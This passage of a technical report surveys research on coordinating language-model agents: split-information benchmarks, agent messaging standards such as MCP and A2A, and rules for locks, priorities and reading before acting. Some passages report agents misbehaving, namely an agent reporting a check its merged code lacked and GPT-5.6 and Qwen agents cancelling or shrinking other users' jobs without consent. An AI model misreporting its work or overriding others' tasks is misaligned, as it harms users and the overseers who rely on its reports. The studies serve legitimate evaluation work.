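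Sun and colleagues also report that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable. Their chart sorts the models by loss, which guarantees a steady pattern, but scores elsewhere in the paper support the general trend. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.95 to 0.87, a loss of 8%. The weakest models lost roughly half, but for some of them the tasks don't meet the first condition of a fair test. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored only 0.58 alone.

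On the constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. A pair can't beat a perfect single agent, which already has all the evidence the pair has, but conversation gives imperfect agents more chances to notice a mistake. A negative gap is therefore a sign that the single agent could have done better, perhaps by checking its work again.

Mixed pairs scored closer to two copies of the stronger model than to two copies of the weaker one. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 with a copy of itself. With GPT-5, it scored 0.76 when it spoke first and 0.71 when GPT-5 did, both above 0.64, the midpoint between the scores of the two models' own pairs. When GPT-4.1-nano was paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the order made almost no difference. In the mazes, it helped to have the stronger model speak first, but that may not carry over to other tasks.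 Three pairings, all with the same weak model, are too few to settle it.

### Whether more turns would help

The limit on conversation length seems to explain little of the loss. In the 17,600 paired runs by Sun and colleagues, 94% of conversations ended because an agent declared the task finished, and only 4% reached the limit of 50 exchanges. Runs that hit the limit scored worse, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.64 for conversations that ended on their own, but leaving them out only reduces the average loss from 28.1% to 27.4%. In the mazes, too, agents usually finished within 20 to 40 messages.

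The limit on turns therefore explains little of the gap. This doesn't show what would happen if agents had to keep talking, or had to spread the same amount of text over more turns. For work on the effect of turn count, Sun and colleagues cite MT-PingEval, a set of games with private information that Eisenstein and colleagues published in 2026. But agents can't correct an error that neither of them notices, however long they talk. The two Grok agents had already agreed on where the wall was, so they had no reason to discuss it again. Sun and colleagues sort such failures into four stages of the conversation and recover part of the loss by changing the prompt.

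### From two agents to a hundred

In larger teams, agents must also collect information from many places. *SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 algorithmic tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list split among the agents. The tasks have three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. At the middle level, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours, as when computing a running total. At the hardest, any agent may need information from any other, as when sorting the whole list.

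The 1,620 experiments covered three open models and three ways of communicating (direct messages, messages to everyone, and shared files). The success rate is the share of agents that submitted the correct final answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 62% at the easiest level, 35% at the middle level and 12% at the hardest. Its average success rate across all tasks fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100.

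Each agent's piece stayed the same size, so adding agents also added data. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the complete data for each team size to a single agent. The table shows their comparison for GPT-OSS-120B, in percent.

| Task level | Data for 2 agents: one agent | Data for 2 agents: team | Data for 100 agents: one agent | Data for 100 agents: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results | 96.7 | 82.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
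| Using neighbours' data | 90.0 | 62.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Reorganising everything | 80.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At the easiest level, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10 as the team grows, while the loss rises from 15% to 50%. Most of the decline in the team's score at this level is due to the amount of data, since the single agent's score also falls, by 77 points. The team still does worse than the overloaded single agent, even though teams are supposed to help when there is too much data for one agent.

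The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Two-agent teams average 62% in this comparison, but the paper's summary by team size gives 34% for pairs running the same model. If the lower figure is right, the loss for pairs is about twice what the 62% average implies. The team scores lower than the single agent under either figure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that near misses were common. At the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on a measure that gives credit for answers close to the right one, and 62% when only exact answers counted. But an agent that never heard from a few of its peers could also come close, so a near miss doesn't prove that the agent had all the data.

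The logs are better evidence. The preprint of *SILO-BENCH* classifies about 300 runs, half of which succeeded. In 29% of all the runs, an agent had demonstrably received all the data but still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37%, an agent submitted its answer too early. One answered 208 instead of 114 after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers, and one team of 100 gave 12 different answers. The categories overlap, but submitting too early was more common than failing to combine complete data. Requiring every agent to hear from all the others before answering would directly address early submission.

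The agents found sensible ways to organise themselves. When the task was to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which collected the results. On the hardest tasks, this arrangement lowered the score because the collecting agent had too much to process.

*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied only sorting and also found that success drops sharply as teams grow. The agents failed to keep a consistent shared record, use the same conventions or stop at the same time. Success improved considerably when agents exchanged basic facts about their data early and the final answer was checked once before the team committed to it.

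### Paired coding

Puzzles make it easy to split information cleanly, but the tasks in *CooperBench* are closer to actual work. Pairs of agents solved about half as many of them as one agent did. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Eight of the paper's authors, who have worked as software engineers, wrote the features and tests and checked that all the features in a set can coexist. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change overlapping code, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes.

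*CooperBench* only partly meets the conditions for a fair test. Both agents could read the starting code, and the single agent failed about half of the tasks, so the tasks were hard even without coordination. Khatua and colleagues found the largest gap between the single agent and the pair on tasks of medium difficulty. On very hard tasks the single agent rarely succeeds, so the pair can't do much worse, and on easy tasks the pair presumably has enough effort left over to coordinate. One small Qwen model showed hardly any gap because it did badly in both setups.

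Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps, but allowing more than 100 actions per agent didn't raise success. A shortage of steps therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this fall might simply reflect the larger number of features that had to work. If each added agent brought another required feature, and each feature succeeded independently, a rate of 69% for two features would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so coordination problems probably account for the rest, although 46 tasks from three sets of features are a small sample.

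### How far the results carry

Almost all of these measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the better models lost less. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested newer models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the month before. They took 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, and varied who held the necessary information and tools. In one arrangement, the agent could ask a single assistant that had everything. In another, six assistants each held a part, and the agent had to find out who could do what.

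Splitting the information and tools among six assistants lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 30 for GPT-5.4, and 11 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 65% of runs with six assistants, and its data are compatible with no drop but also with a drop of about 30 points. Averaged over the four models, runs with six assistants cost $1.06 each, at least twice as much as runs in the simpler arrangements.

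The trend is encouraging for teams built with current models, but the test measures something narrower than teamwork because only one agent pursued the task. The assistants all ran GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning and, unlike people in a real company, never referred the agent to a colleague. In 72 of the 118 failures with six assistants, the agent approached the right assistant but didn't get a fact it needed. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the assistant answered badly. Vals AI and Lyu et al. tested models of the GPT-6 generation, but their main agents started with the whole assignment, so those results don't show what happens when information is split.

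The mazes can no longer distinguish the best models, since GPT-5 already scored 0.99 in pairs and lost little on ten-by-ten grids. A test for current models would need harder puzzles that a single agent still solves reliably.

These tests also divide information artificially, for example by hiding random parts of a map from each agent. A sensible developer would divide a repository by module, so that each agent has most of what it needs, and a team working this way should lose less than one given a random split. Real repositories also have file paths and function names that mean the same to every agent, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately chose material without a shared vocabulary.

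In another respect the puzzles are too easy. Half of a six-by-six maze fits into a short message, so the agents could have avoided most of the trouble by copying out their maps and stating how they numbered the cells. Agents that each hold half of a large repository have to choose what to mention, because half is too much for one message. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real work for reasons like this. Choosing what to mention is harder still in hidden profiles, where the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option.

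The prompt also affects the result. Davidson and colleagues told every agent that the game was timed and that it should hurry up. The single agent got the same instruction but could see the whole map, whereas an agent in a pair could save time by not describing its map. The gap therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a developer should measure it with the prompt the team will use.

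Unequal resources are a weaker objection here than in the comparisons where the team had the larger budget and won. In the mazes and in the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, the pair could exchange dozens of messages but still lost to a single agent that gave one answer and got one chance to revise it. The comparison isn't exact, because the single agent may have reasoned for a long time before its one answer, and providers often don't reveal how much text a model generates while reasoning.

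For the refund team, a developer could do 100 runs with one agent that has the whole repository and 100 runs with two agents that each have the half they would have in practice. If the repository is too large for one agent, the developer can use a smaller repository with the same structure, although the larger one will probably have more facts that an agent could fail to mention.

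## Choosing a message format

When the payments agent writes "The refund function is ready", the orders agent can't tell whether the payments agent has tested the function, is guessing, or wants something done. A message format can require the sender to say which. Computer scientists designed such formats for software agents in the 1990s, and one objection to them also applies to language models.

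### Agent languages of the 1990s

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, appeared in the early 1990s. Each KQML message names the act the sender is performing, such as asking or telling. Sander and colleagues describe its successor, FIPA-ACL, as the first organised effort to standardise communication among agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, based it on speech-act theory, the philosophical view that people perform acts, such as promising or ordering, by speaking. A FIPA-ACL message has separate fields for the act, sender, receiver and content, and another field can name the vocabulary the content uses.

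In the refund task, "the order total is 40" could be a fact, a proposal or an instruction to refund 40. Labelling the message as inform, propose or request makes clear which is meant. The label also lets ordinary software track a conversation, for example by listing every request without a reply. Such a list would have shown the unanswered questions in the *CooperBench* runs.

FIPA-ACL goes further and defines each act by the sender's beliefs and intentions. A sender may inform a receiver of something only if the sender believes it, intends the receiver to believe it too, and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on it. The sender uses a separate act, confirm, for something the receiver is unsure about, but the message doesn't include a probability.

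In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside the sender can check these conditions. Suppose the payments agent wrongly informs the orders agent that the refund function takes dollars. If it believes this, it has made an honest mistake and followed the rule; otherwise it has broken the rule. The message is the same in both cases, so the receiver can't enforce the rule, and a company buying an agent can't test whether it complies.

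Some agents of that time at least stored their beliefs as an explicit list that their own developers could read, but a language model has no such list. When an agent in *CooperBench* reported a check that the merged code did not contain, no one could tell from the message whether the agent had lost track of its work or made the report up. Asking the agent what it believed would only have produced more text, and the same model can give opposite answers in two runs on the same input.

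The alternative is to define an act by what it publicly commits the sender to. An inform message, for example, could commit the payments agent to naming the file and lines it based its claim on, and to withdrawing the claim if they contradict it. The orders agent can check whether the payments agent does both without knowing what it believes.

### The standards in use

Current standards specify how programs find each other, exchange data and track a job's progress, so companies don't have to build a separate connection for every pair of systems. They mostly leave out communicative acts and agents' beliefs.

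Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the program that runs the agent first requests a list of tools from a server. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool, the program sends the tool's name and the inputs, and the server returns a result. A tool can also have a schema for its output, in which case the server's results must match it and the receiving program should check that they do.

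A schema check can confirm that a value is a number, but not that it is in the right unit. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns a temperature, which the schema defines as a number and a written description gives in Celsius. A server that returned 72, meaning Fahrenheit, would still pass the check. An `amount` field for refunds has the same weakness. Naming the field `amountInCents` at least puts the unit where both agents will see it.

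The July version also made MCP stateless, meaning that each request carries everything the server needs to handle it. If a job takes several calls, the server can return a label, such as a shopping basket number, which the model has to include in later calls but might leave out. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release announcement, reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the label.

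Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents that may come from different companies. Neither agent sees the other's memory, plans or tools. Google launched A2A in April 2025, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both A2A and MCP since 17 August 2026, and no single vendor controls either standard.

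The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a more decentralised open-source project, in which agents connect directly to one another. Sander and colleagues describe three layers. One handles identity and encryption, another lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, and the third contains standard descriptions of what each agent offers. Of the nine protocols they examined in 2025, only ANP and one other let agents agree on a new message format while running.

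### One A2A task from discovery to result

Suppose the payments agent now belongs to an outside payment company, so the shop's orders agent can't read its code. The orders agent needs to refund a 40-dollar order. The table shows how the task proceeds under version 1.0 of A2A, with shortened identifiers.

| Step | Main fields | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | `name`, `skills`, `supportedInterfaces`, `capabilities` | Payments agent; issues refunds; web address and protocol version; can stream updates |
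| Request | `messageId`, `role`, `parts` | msg-1; user; the text "Refund order 1182" and the data amount 40, currency USD |
| Task created | `id`, `contextId`, `status` | task-7; ctx-3; submitted, then working |
| Question | `status` | input required, with the message "What is the reason for the refund?" |
| Reply | `messageId`, `taskId`, `parts` | msg-2; task-7; "The item arrived damaged" |
| Result | `artifacts`, `status` | a receipt for amount 40, currency USD; completed |

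Discovery starts with a file called the agent card, which the payments agent publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists, in order of preference, the addresses where other programs can reach the payments agent, and the orders agent uses the first one it supports. The card also describes the payments agent's skills, with example requests.

The orders agent then sends a message made up of parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. The role "user" means only that the message goes from client to server, so it applies even when the client is an agent.

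The payments agent creates a task here, although it could answer a simple request with a single message. The task identifier lets the orders agent check progress, and the context identifier groups related tasks. When the payments agent needs the reason for the refund, it sets the task to "input required". The orders agent includes the task identifier in its reply, so the reply continues the same task instead of starting a new one.

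In A2A, the first call waits by default until the task ends or needs input, according to the field definitions in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Another passage in the specification requires the call to return immediately, but the field definitions take precedence. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, identifies the default wait as the most likely reason long jobs time out. A client with a slow job can ask for an immediate return and then check the task at intervals, keep a stream open or have updates sent to a web address.

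The result arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and the status changes to "completed". The task then accepts no more messages. In this example every field is valid, but the payments agent reads amounts in cents, so the customer gets 40 cents. The payments agent asked about the reason for the refund but not the amount, because nothing about the amount looked wrong.

### What the fields guarantee

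A2A gives stronger guarantees about results than about messages. A client that loses its connection and reconnects may miss some status messages, and the specification forbids clients from relying on messages for critical information. If the payments agent mentions in a progress update that its amounts are in cents, the orders agent may never see it, so that fact belongs in an artifact. When the server sends updates to a web address, it must try at least once, and the same update may arrive twice. A shop that records a refund for each refund update it receives could record the same refund twice.

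A2A requires encrypted connections in production, and the server must authenticate every request. An agent card can also carry a cryptographic signature, which establishes who published it. The signature does not verify the agent's skills, because the publisher wrote the list and A2A does not test them. MCP addresses a similar risk by requiring programs to treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

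The task status is also the working agent's own report. "Completed" means the payments agent considers the job a success. Gupta's coding agents were barely better than chance at judging their own work, so a client should test the result before acting on this status.

Both standards help with failures that a program can recognise. In MCP, a tool that rejects a past date returns an error explaining why. The program should pass this error to the model, which can correct the date and try again. An unknown tool name produces a different kind of error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. But a mistaken refund of 40 cents triggers no error. Neither standard requires the receiver to show that it understood a result. The success code that a client returns for an A2A update confirms only that the update arrived.

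Neither MCP's tool results nor A2A's core objects have a field for confidence or evidence. MCP has an optional annotation called `priority`, which runs from 0 to 1 and could easily be mistaken for a probability, but Model Context Protocol defines it as how important the data is. In one example, an image has a priority of 0.9, and an agent would be wrong to read that as a 90% chance of being right.

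A2A does allow developers to add such fields. Messages and artifacts have a free-form `metadata` field, and developers can define extensions that give its contents a fixed meaning. One example in the specification is a citations extension that lists a source's title, authors, address, access date and the relevant passage. Another example adds a location with a figure for its accuracy. The core standard requires neither extension.

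An added field can also disappear without warning. Under A2A, programs should ignore fields they don't recognise, and agents should ignore extensions they don't support. If the payments agent puts "probability: 0.6" in the metadata, the software at the other end may never pass it to the orders agent's model. To prevent this, the payments agent can mark the extension as required in its card, and clients must then support it. A cruder solution is to repeat the number in the message text.

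### Sending what would change a decision

Experiments that give the same task to teams using different formats can test whether a format improves results. Fleming and colleagues' results on ambiguous questions favour formats that give agents information they would otherwise lack, such as a list of possible readings.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (REP; Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a different addition to the message. An agent using REP sends its decision with a sensitivity, which states how the decision would change if conditions changed. A shop's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. A supplier that sees only the order for 120 can't tell whether demand has risen permanently or the shop is restocking once.

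REP works in rounds. In round $t$, agent $i$ has a set of coordination variables $\theta_i^t$, such as a target for its stock, and private constraints $c_i$. Its policy $\pi_i$ turns these into a decision $d_i^t$ and a sensitivity $s_i^t$. The protocol then combines the sensitivities of the agent's neighbours $N_i$ and adjusts the variables for the next round:

$$(d_i^t, s_i^t) = \pi_i(\theta_i^t, c_i), \qquad \theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^t + \operatorname{Agg}_{j \in N_i}(s_j^t).$$

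The combining step, Agg, can be a numerical rule or a language model that reads the sensitivities and proposes the adjustment. If the whole group has to settle on one value, such as the price of a cinema ticket, REP takes the median. With proposals of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 60 dollars, the median is 10, while the mean is almost 20.

Chopra and colleagues compared REP with agents that sent their decisions and reasons in free text. One test was the Beer Game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next. Orders take time to arrive, so small changes in demand tend to cause larger swings at each step up the chain. After customer demand doubled in the fourth round, teams using REP stabilized within three or four rounds, while the free-text teams took more than ten. Total costs over 20 rounds were $4,251 with REP and $7,300 without it.

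In another test, 20 agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on a film outing. With REP, 70 to 75% of them agreed, even when each agent could reach only some of the others. With free text, at most 35% agreed. In the third test, 12 fishing companies shared waters. REP kept the fish stock above a critical level for two seasons longer than free text did and prevented the 2.5% loss that companies using free text made, but it only delayed the stock's collapse.

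The evidence is weaker than these differences suggest. All the agents ran Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, and each setup had only three to five trials. The improvements of 41 to 100% given in the abstract exclude the fishing test, where they ranged from 16 to 29%. The results for free text also conflict. In one comparison, free-text groups of up to 20 agents agreed within 7 to 10 rounds, but in another, a group of 20 never agreed, even when every agent could communicate with all the others.

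The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the message, because REP adds both sensitivities and a step that combines them, and the free-text agents had no equivalent step. A fairer comparison would have given the free-text reasons to a combining model too. The paper uses "A2A" as a name for its free-text style of messaging. It does not test the A2A standard, which could carry sensitivities in an ordinary text part.

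Chopra and colleagues also don't compare how many tokens the two methods used. At 200 agents, exchanging sensitivities took 3% of the running time, and model calls and waiting took the rest. The experiments didn't test recovery from false reports or late messages, because they assumed that all agents are honest and act synchronously.

The idea may still be useful for split information, where an agent often can't tell which of its facts its partner needs. Suppose the orders agent writes: "I will pass the stored total unchanged. If the function expects cents, I will multiply by 100 first." The orders agent doesn't know the unit, but it has revealed the assumption behind its decision, so the payments agent can correct that assumption at once. This works only if the orders agent realises that the unit could matter.

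### A sample handoff message

The payments agent could send the following message when both agents work on the same repository. The last column gives the failure each field is meant to prevent.

| Field | Content | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | `refund(amount)` expects whole US cents. To refund 40 dollars, pass 4000. | Two readings of the same word or number |
| Evidence | The function's comment reads "amount in cents", and its test passes 1999 for an item priced at $19.99. | Assertions with nothing behind them |
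| Source | `payments/refund.py`, lines 12–31, and `tests/test_refund.py`, line 8, in version 8f3a2c | Claims that nobody can check, or that a later edit has made false |
| Probability | 0.97 that passing 4000 refunds exactly 40 dollars | Treating a guess as a fact, or checking everything equally |
| Open questions | I haven't seen how the shop stores order totals. Are they in dollars or cents? Do any orders use another currency? | Gaps that each agent assumes the other has covered |
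| Requested action | Convert totals to cents before calling `refund`, run the 40-dollar test, and reply with its output or your reason for not running it. | Messages that the receiver reads and then ignores |

The worked example in the claim matters more than the claim's wording. "Expects cents" would probably have been enough here, but a pair of numbers is harder to misread. A worked example would also have helped the Grok agents in the maze. One of them could have written that the cell (1,2) is in the top row, third from the left.

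The source names a version of the code because files change while agents work. If someone edits `refund.py` an hour later, the orders agent can see that the claim refers to an older version. The message requests an action because the most common failure Khatua and colleagues found in *CooperBench* was that agents ignored what their partners had announced. A reply that contains a test result is better than "understood", which an agent can write without having changed anything.

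The probability refers to an event that a test can settle. "97% confident in this message" would be useless because nobody could later check whether the message had come true. The probability is useful only if the agent is calibrated, and calibrating a model is a separate problem.

A short script can enforce part of this format by checking that the cited files and lines exist, that they contain the quoted words, and that every request gets a reply. Having the script copy the lines from the file is safer still, since a model may misquote them. But the script can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, a comment that reads "amount in cents" may be out of date, so the requested action includes a test.

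### What a rigid format costs

The sample message takes roughly 150 to 200 tokens, while "The refund function is ready. Call it with the order total" takes about a dozen. Ten messages as long as the sample would have used at least 30% of the 4,800 tokens each team had in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The extra length hardly matters for agents that use millions of tokens on a task. Even so, an agent shouldn't need six fields to report that it has started work. The full form makes most sense when the receiver will build on the claim.

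Compulsory fields can also produce false information. An agent that has to enter a probability will enter one even without any basis for it, and an agent that has to cite evidence may cite a line it never read. The format should therefore accept "unknown" and "none". It should also have room for free text, because some important facts won't fit any field. If the refund function silently rejects amounts above 500 dollars, the payments agent needs somewhere to mention it. The Beer Game gives slight support for keeping words alongside numbers. With REP, costs were 4,251 dollars when agents described their sensitivities in words and 4,680 dollars when they sent only numbers, probably because agents could use words to explain, for example, that a rise in demand looked temporary.

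Public standards also create maintenance work. Ghumare reports that almost all the A2A guides from 2025 are now wrong about individual fields. Version 1.0 changed the structure of the agent card, and a request that doesn't specify a version counts as version 0.3, so an agent that supports only 1.0 rejects it. MCP now keeps outdated features working for at least 12 months, which gives developers time to adapt.

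Agora, a research protocol from Oxford, lets agents agree on a message format, or write a new one, before they exchange data. Sander and colleagues, drawing on Agora's designers, explain the trade-off behind this approach. A protocol can handle many kinds of message, run efficiently or be easy for any agent to adopt, but it can't be the best at all three. Negotiating a format gives agents flexibility but requires extra messages. It also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, since both agents could accept a field called `amount` and still use different units for it.

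A2A adds little for two coding agents in the same repository, because their developer controls both and can put the sample format in their instructions. It is more useful when the payments agent belongs to another company, since it handles discovery, authentication and task tracking. The developer can then send the same six fields as an artifact. Before using the connection for real orders, the developer should run a trial refund of a known amount.

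## Setting rules for turns, shared work and authority

Even with clear messages, the payments agent and the orders agent could edit the same file at the same time, or the orders agent could release the refund button before reading a warning from its partner. So a team also needs rules about which agents may act simultaneously, how they claim work, what they must read before acting, who decides, and where the team keeps its shared record.

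### Acting at the same time

Suppose both agents need to change `orders.py` and `refund.py`, and an agent has to lock a file before editing it. If the orders agent locks `orders.py` and the payments agent locks `refund.py`, they are deadlocked, because each is waiting for the other to release a file. In 1965 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a version in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right and hold it while waiting for the other, none of them can eat.

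In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of one language model play the dining philosophers for up to 30 steps. An agent could see which forks it held and whether the ones beside it were free. At each step it could take a fork, put down what it held, or wait. When all the agents chose at the same moment, three copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 19 of 20 runs. When they could also send their neighbours a short message at each step, they deadlocked in every run. With five copies, the rate was 25% without messages and 65% with them. When the agents took turns, so that each saw what the others had just done, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in only 2 of 80 runs.

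In one of the deadlocked runs, all three agents reasoned that a consistent order would prevent trouble, and all three took the fork on their right. Each agent's right fork was a different fork, so each ended up holding one. A consistent order prevents deadlock when it ranks the forks, for example if every agent takes the lower-numbered of its two forks first.

Agents that think alike therefore do worse than agents that act at random. If each of $n$ agents independently takes its right fork with probability $q$ and otherwise its left, they all choose the same side with probability

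$$q^n + (1-q)^n.$$

Three agents that flip coins all reach for the fork on the same side 25% of the time. If each agent reaches for the right-hand fork 90% of the time, the chance that all choose the same side is 73% for three agents, 59% for five and 35% for ten. The formula covers only one step with all forks free, but the results follow the same pattern. In a revised version of the paper, five agents acting at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, while five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90%. With ten copies, the rate fell to 10%.

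Messages didn't help GPT-5.2 because they arrived one step late, after the sender had acted, and because agents often didn't do what they had announced. Three rounds of messages before anyone acted cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to about zero, but took four to five times as many model calls. Letting agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

Adding one paragraph to the prompt worked as well as the three rounds. It told agents in odd and even seats to start with forks on opposite sides, and none of the 20 runs deadlocked. Under this rule, some neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the one that fails to get it holds no fork, so the agents can't all be holding one fork and waiting for another. A prompt that told agents to randomise when they committed also prevented deadlock, but the group ate less than half as many meals.

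The first version of the paper concluded that language models struggle to coordinate simultaneous actions. The revised version attributes this difficulty to the rules around the models. That explanation is more convincing because the same model went from 90% to zero when only the prompt changed. The two refund agents could use an equally short rule, such as locking files in alphabetical order. Whichever agent locks `orders.py` first can then lock `refund.py`, while the other waits without holding a lock.

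Agents can still get stuck when they take turns. Claude Opus 4.5 agents got stuck in 60% of runs with turns, mostly because they kept waiting for each other. A rule about turns should therefore also specify who has to move.

### Deciding whose request comes first

An ordering rule prevents agents from blocking each other, but it doesn't determine whose work matters most. This becomes a problem when agents serve different people and share a scarce resource.

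Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used up to five models from 2026 and 77 scenarios, 74 of which they are releasing as a test called MAMUBench. In the four settings, researchers' jobs shared an overnight token budget, programmers needed their changes tested and merged before a software release, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients, and groups ordered food and made bookings.

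The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores as a percentage of the best possible outcome. Team members could message each other.

| Setting | Coordinator | Team | Fix | Team with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | a leader told to rank jobs by value | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | a stated priority order and a leader that drops the last item | 97 |
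| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | explicit booking rules | 95.3 |
| Group orders | about twice the team's rate | – | no order until the agent has read its messages | rescued 73% of failed runs, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them |

In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. Somebody had to decide which jobs to drop, but no agent was responsible for the whole budget. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams that could not exchange messages did even worse, reaching 7% of the best outcome with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

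Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of leader improved the score at every team size, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on control of the tools. In the software-release setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the release manager's priorities, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if they were also told to drop the last change. That setting had only three scenarios, and Paliskara and colleagues ran the best version five times on each.

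A group of agents can score well while harming individual users. In the token-budget setting, agents built on GPT-5.6 and Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who cares about consent can't rely on the score to detect the problem and has to state who may cancel whose work.

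At the clinic, each urgent patient had an agent, and making room for that patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. Opus 5 tended to book the urgent patient on a later day instead. Missing information wasn't the main cause, because in scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Teams without direct messages outperformed teams with them, 81.0% to 69.5% in comparable runs, perhaps because the agents could still read each other's notes in the patient records.

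The most effective instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Teams with these rules beat both the coordinator and the leader that ranked jobs by value, but neither of those had the rules, and both might have improved with them.

### Reading before acting

In each group order, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99% of runs, depending on the model. But in only 47 to 67% of runs was the request in the agent's context when it placed the order, because new messages weren't added until its next turn. Orders honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had it in context, and 19 to 36% of the time when it didn't.

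Letting only a leader place the order didn't help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with this rule, the agents honoured the request in 47% of them, compared with 46% in plain reruns with no changes. A leader can still order before reading its messages. The researchers then had the software block the order until the agent had read everything it had received. This raised the figure to 73% for Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, it was 62%, compared with 30% in plain reruns.

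Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun without any fix, so the 73% figure alone would exaggerate the benefit.

Written rules against ordering early and overriding others helped somewhat, but Claude teams still performed well below the coordinator. Having software enforce a reading rule, where possible, is probably better than relying on the agent to remember it. The refund team could disable the release button while either agent has unread messages. If agents write constantly, the block also needs a cut-off time, or it will never lift.

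However, in 32 to 44% of orders, depending on the model, the agent ignored a request that was in its context. In 65 to 77% of runs, again depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the dish the user had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that these changes caused the lower scores.

### Agents that withhold help

Agents in group orders have competing requests to consider. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examined a simpler situation, in which agents lose nothing by helping and all have the same goal. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, 100 in total. Each agent always had two tasks, each task needed four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could make requests, send pieces and submit tasks without limit, and they kept a copy of everything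 they sent. The prompt told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows how many tasks each of eight models completed, as a percentage of that number. In the second and third columns of results, software handled one half of the exchange instead of the model.

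| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests | With explicit rules | With a bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
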